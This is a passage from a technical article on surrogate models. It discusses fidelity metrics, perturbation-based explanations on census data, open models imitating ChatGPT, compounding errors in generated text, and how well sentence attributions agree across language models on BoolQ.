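Eshbaugh concludes that the network is much less linear in the low-income range. This may be right, but λ also falls if the network's predictions vary less there. With a squared gap of 0.10 between network and surrogate, a prediction variance of 0.29 would give a λ of 0.66, while a variance of 0.14 would give a λ of 0.29. The surrogate's error against the true prices was lower in the low-income range than in the middle. Reporting the squared gap alongside λ would distinguish the two explanations.

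In the high-income range, λ stayed the same, but the surrogate became more accurate than the network. Both had moved away from the data, and the network's extra flexibility now made its predictions worse. Fidelity can therefore hold steady while both models get worse. A network that predicts medical insurance costs shows a related problem. Its surrogate reached a λ of 0.92, but explained only 67% of the variation in true costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate missed only a small part of the network's behaviour, but that part included what made the network better than a linear model.

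Some surrogates are trained mostly on impossible records, even though they are used to explain decisions about real people. To explain a single decision, a common method adds random noise to that person's data and trains the surrogate on the original model's outputs for the altered records. Burger applied this to census records and found that 72.9% of the generated records broke physical constraints, for example by having a negative capital gain. The rate was 73.2% even when the noise preserved correlations between features.

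### Language models that imitate other models

For a language model, unfamiliar inputs include new subjects and new kinds of task. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. These surrogates followed instructions better and took on its style, but fell short of ChatGPT in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers' ratings barely reflected these shortfalls.

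A plausible explanation is that the training examples cover style more broadly than they cover knowledge. Almost every answer contains information about style, so a surrogate can apply the style to any subject, but an answer about French history contains no information about Peruvian law. Imitation would then work on tasks the examples cover and leave the surrogate's knowledge of other subjects mostly unchanged. Subliminal learning is an exception, because a trait passes through data that seem unrelated to it.

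The surrogate's ability matters too. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* concludes that two groups with equally capable base models could easily copy each other's style and behaviour. Its results date from 2023, when open models were much weaker than ChatGPT. Ramesh and colleagues' 2025 experiments, described in the previous section, show that training on a larger model's outputs can improve more than style, though mainly in the smallest models.

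### When a surrogate continues its own text

A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. A surrogate trained only on the original's texts learns to continue the original's words, but in use it has to continue its own. One different word may lead to a sentence that the original would never have written, and so to inputs unlike those in the query set.

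A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the surrogate chooses a different word from the original with probability ε at each step, as long as the text so far could have come from the original. After T words, it has made no such departure with probability

(1 − ε)ᵀ.

If a surrogate has a chance ε of departing from its original's choice at each word, the chance that it writes T words without departing is (1 − ε)^T, or 37% for ε = 1% and T = 100. The number of words that differ depends on what the surrogate does after a departure. If it immediately returns to choosing as the original would, about one word in 100 will differ on average. In the worst case, it disagrees with the original at every later word, and about 37 words in 100 differ on average. While εT is small, the worst-case number of differing words is about εT²/2, so it grows with the square of the text's length.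 Both kinds of surrogate would show 99% agreement if they were measured only on texts the original wrote.

Real surrogates fall between these extremes. Many departures from the original are harmless, such as choosing "large" instead of "big", and a capable model can often recover from an error. Drift should be worst where an early error changes everything that follows, as in a long calculation.

The usual remedy is to have the surrogate generate part of the training text, then train it on the original's next-word probabilities at each point in that text. The query set then includes the surrogate's own mistakes, so the surrogate can learn how the original would continue after them. Similarly, in the earlier two-input example, training never changes one weight because its input is always zero, and a query with a nonzero value for that input would provide the missing information.

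This remedy requires querying the original throughout training, because the surrogate's text changes as it learns. Early in training, that text may be so poor that it is unlike the original's training data too, which makes the original's outputs less useful. The method also covers only text the surrogate writes in response to the training prompts, so it does not solve the problem of new subjects.

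### The same answer for different reasons

Two language models can give the same answer to a question but rely on different parts of the text. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can use an open model to explain a closed one. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. The main test was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

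For each question x, they computed the log-odds ℓ(x), the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities for the two answers. They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change:

attribution of a sentence = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without the sentence).

Two models would have identical attributions if their log-odds matched on every complete and shortened text, but small differences in log-odds can produce quite different attributions. Suppose removing a sentence lowers one model's log-odds of "yes" from 3.0 to 2.5 and raises another's from 3.2 to 3.4. Both models still answer "yes" with similar confidence, but the sentence supports that answer in the first model and weakens it in the second.

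Chlenski and colleagues measured similarity by r², the squared correlation between two models' values. Across all pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. When they removed single words instead of sentences, the median for attributions dropped to 0.168. Repeated measurements of the same model had an r² of at least 0.913, so randomness in the measurement does not explain the gap.

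Part of the gap comes from how r² works. Suppose two models have average log-odds of +2 when the correct answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no", and each varies independently around these averages with a variance of 1. If both answers are equally common, the correlation over all questions is 4/5, so r² is 0.64. But among questions with the same correct answer, r² is zero. The overall r² is high only because both models usually favor the correct answer. Attributions are differences, so this common shift between "yes" and "no" questions cancels out.

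When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer, the gap between predictions and attributions nearly disappeared. The medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions on questions whose answer was "yes", and 0.407 and 0.429 on the others. Among questions that both models answered correctly, attributions were more similar than predictions, with medians of 0.559 and 0.214 where the answer was "yes". This reversal occurs partly because the selection excludes all cases where the models' log-odds have opposite signs, which narrows the range of predictions. Matching predictions do not imply matching attributions, but the overall medians exaggerate how much worse attributions match.

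These models were not deliberately trained on one another's outputs, so the results concern independent models more than trained copies. Training a surrogate only on the original's log-odds for complete texts would leave its answers to shortened texts unchecked. Including shortened texts among the queries would address this. Burger's census experiments show a similar weakness in simple surrogates trained on their original's outputs. Changing how the random records were generated altered the surrogates' coefficients, which serve as the explanation, but did not comparably change how well their predictions matched the original's.

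Similar internal processing did not guarantee similar attributions either. The open models had similar attention patterns, which describe how strongly a model draws on each part of the text, with a median r² of 0.904 between models. But one model's attention to a sentence barely predicted the effect of removing that sentence from another model's input, with a median r² of 0.002.

Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o, a closed one. In the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time. Picking at random would give 29%, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63%. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions on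 which its choice of sentence was reliable.
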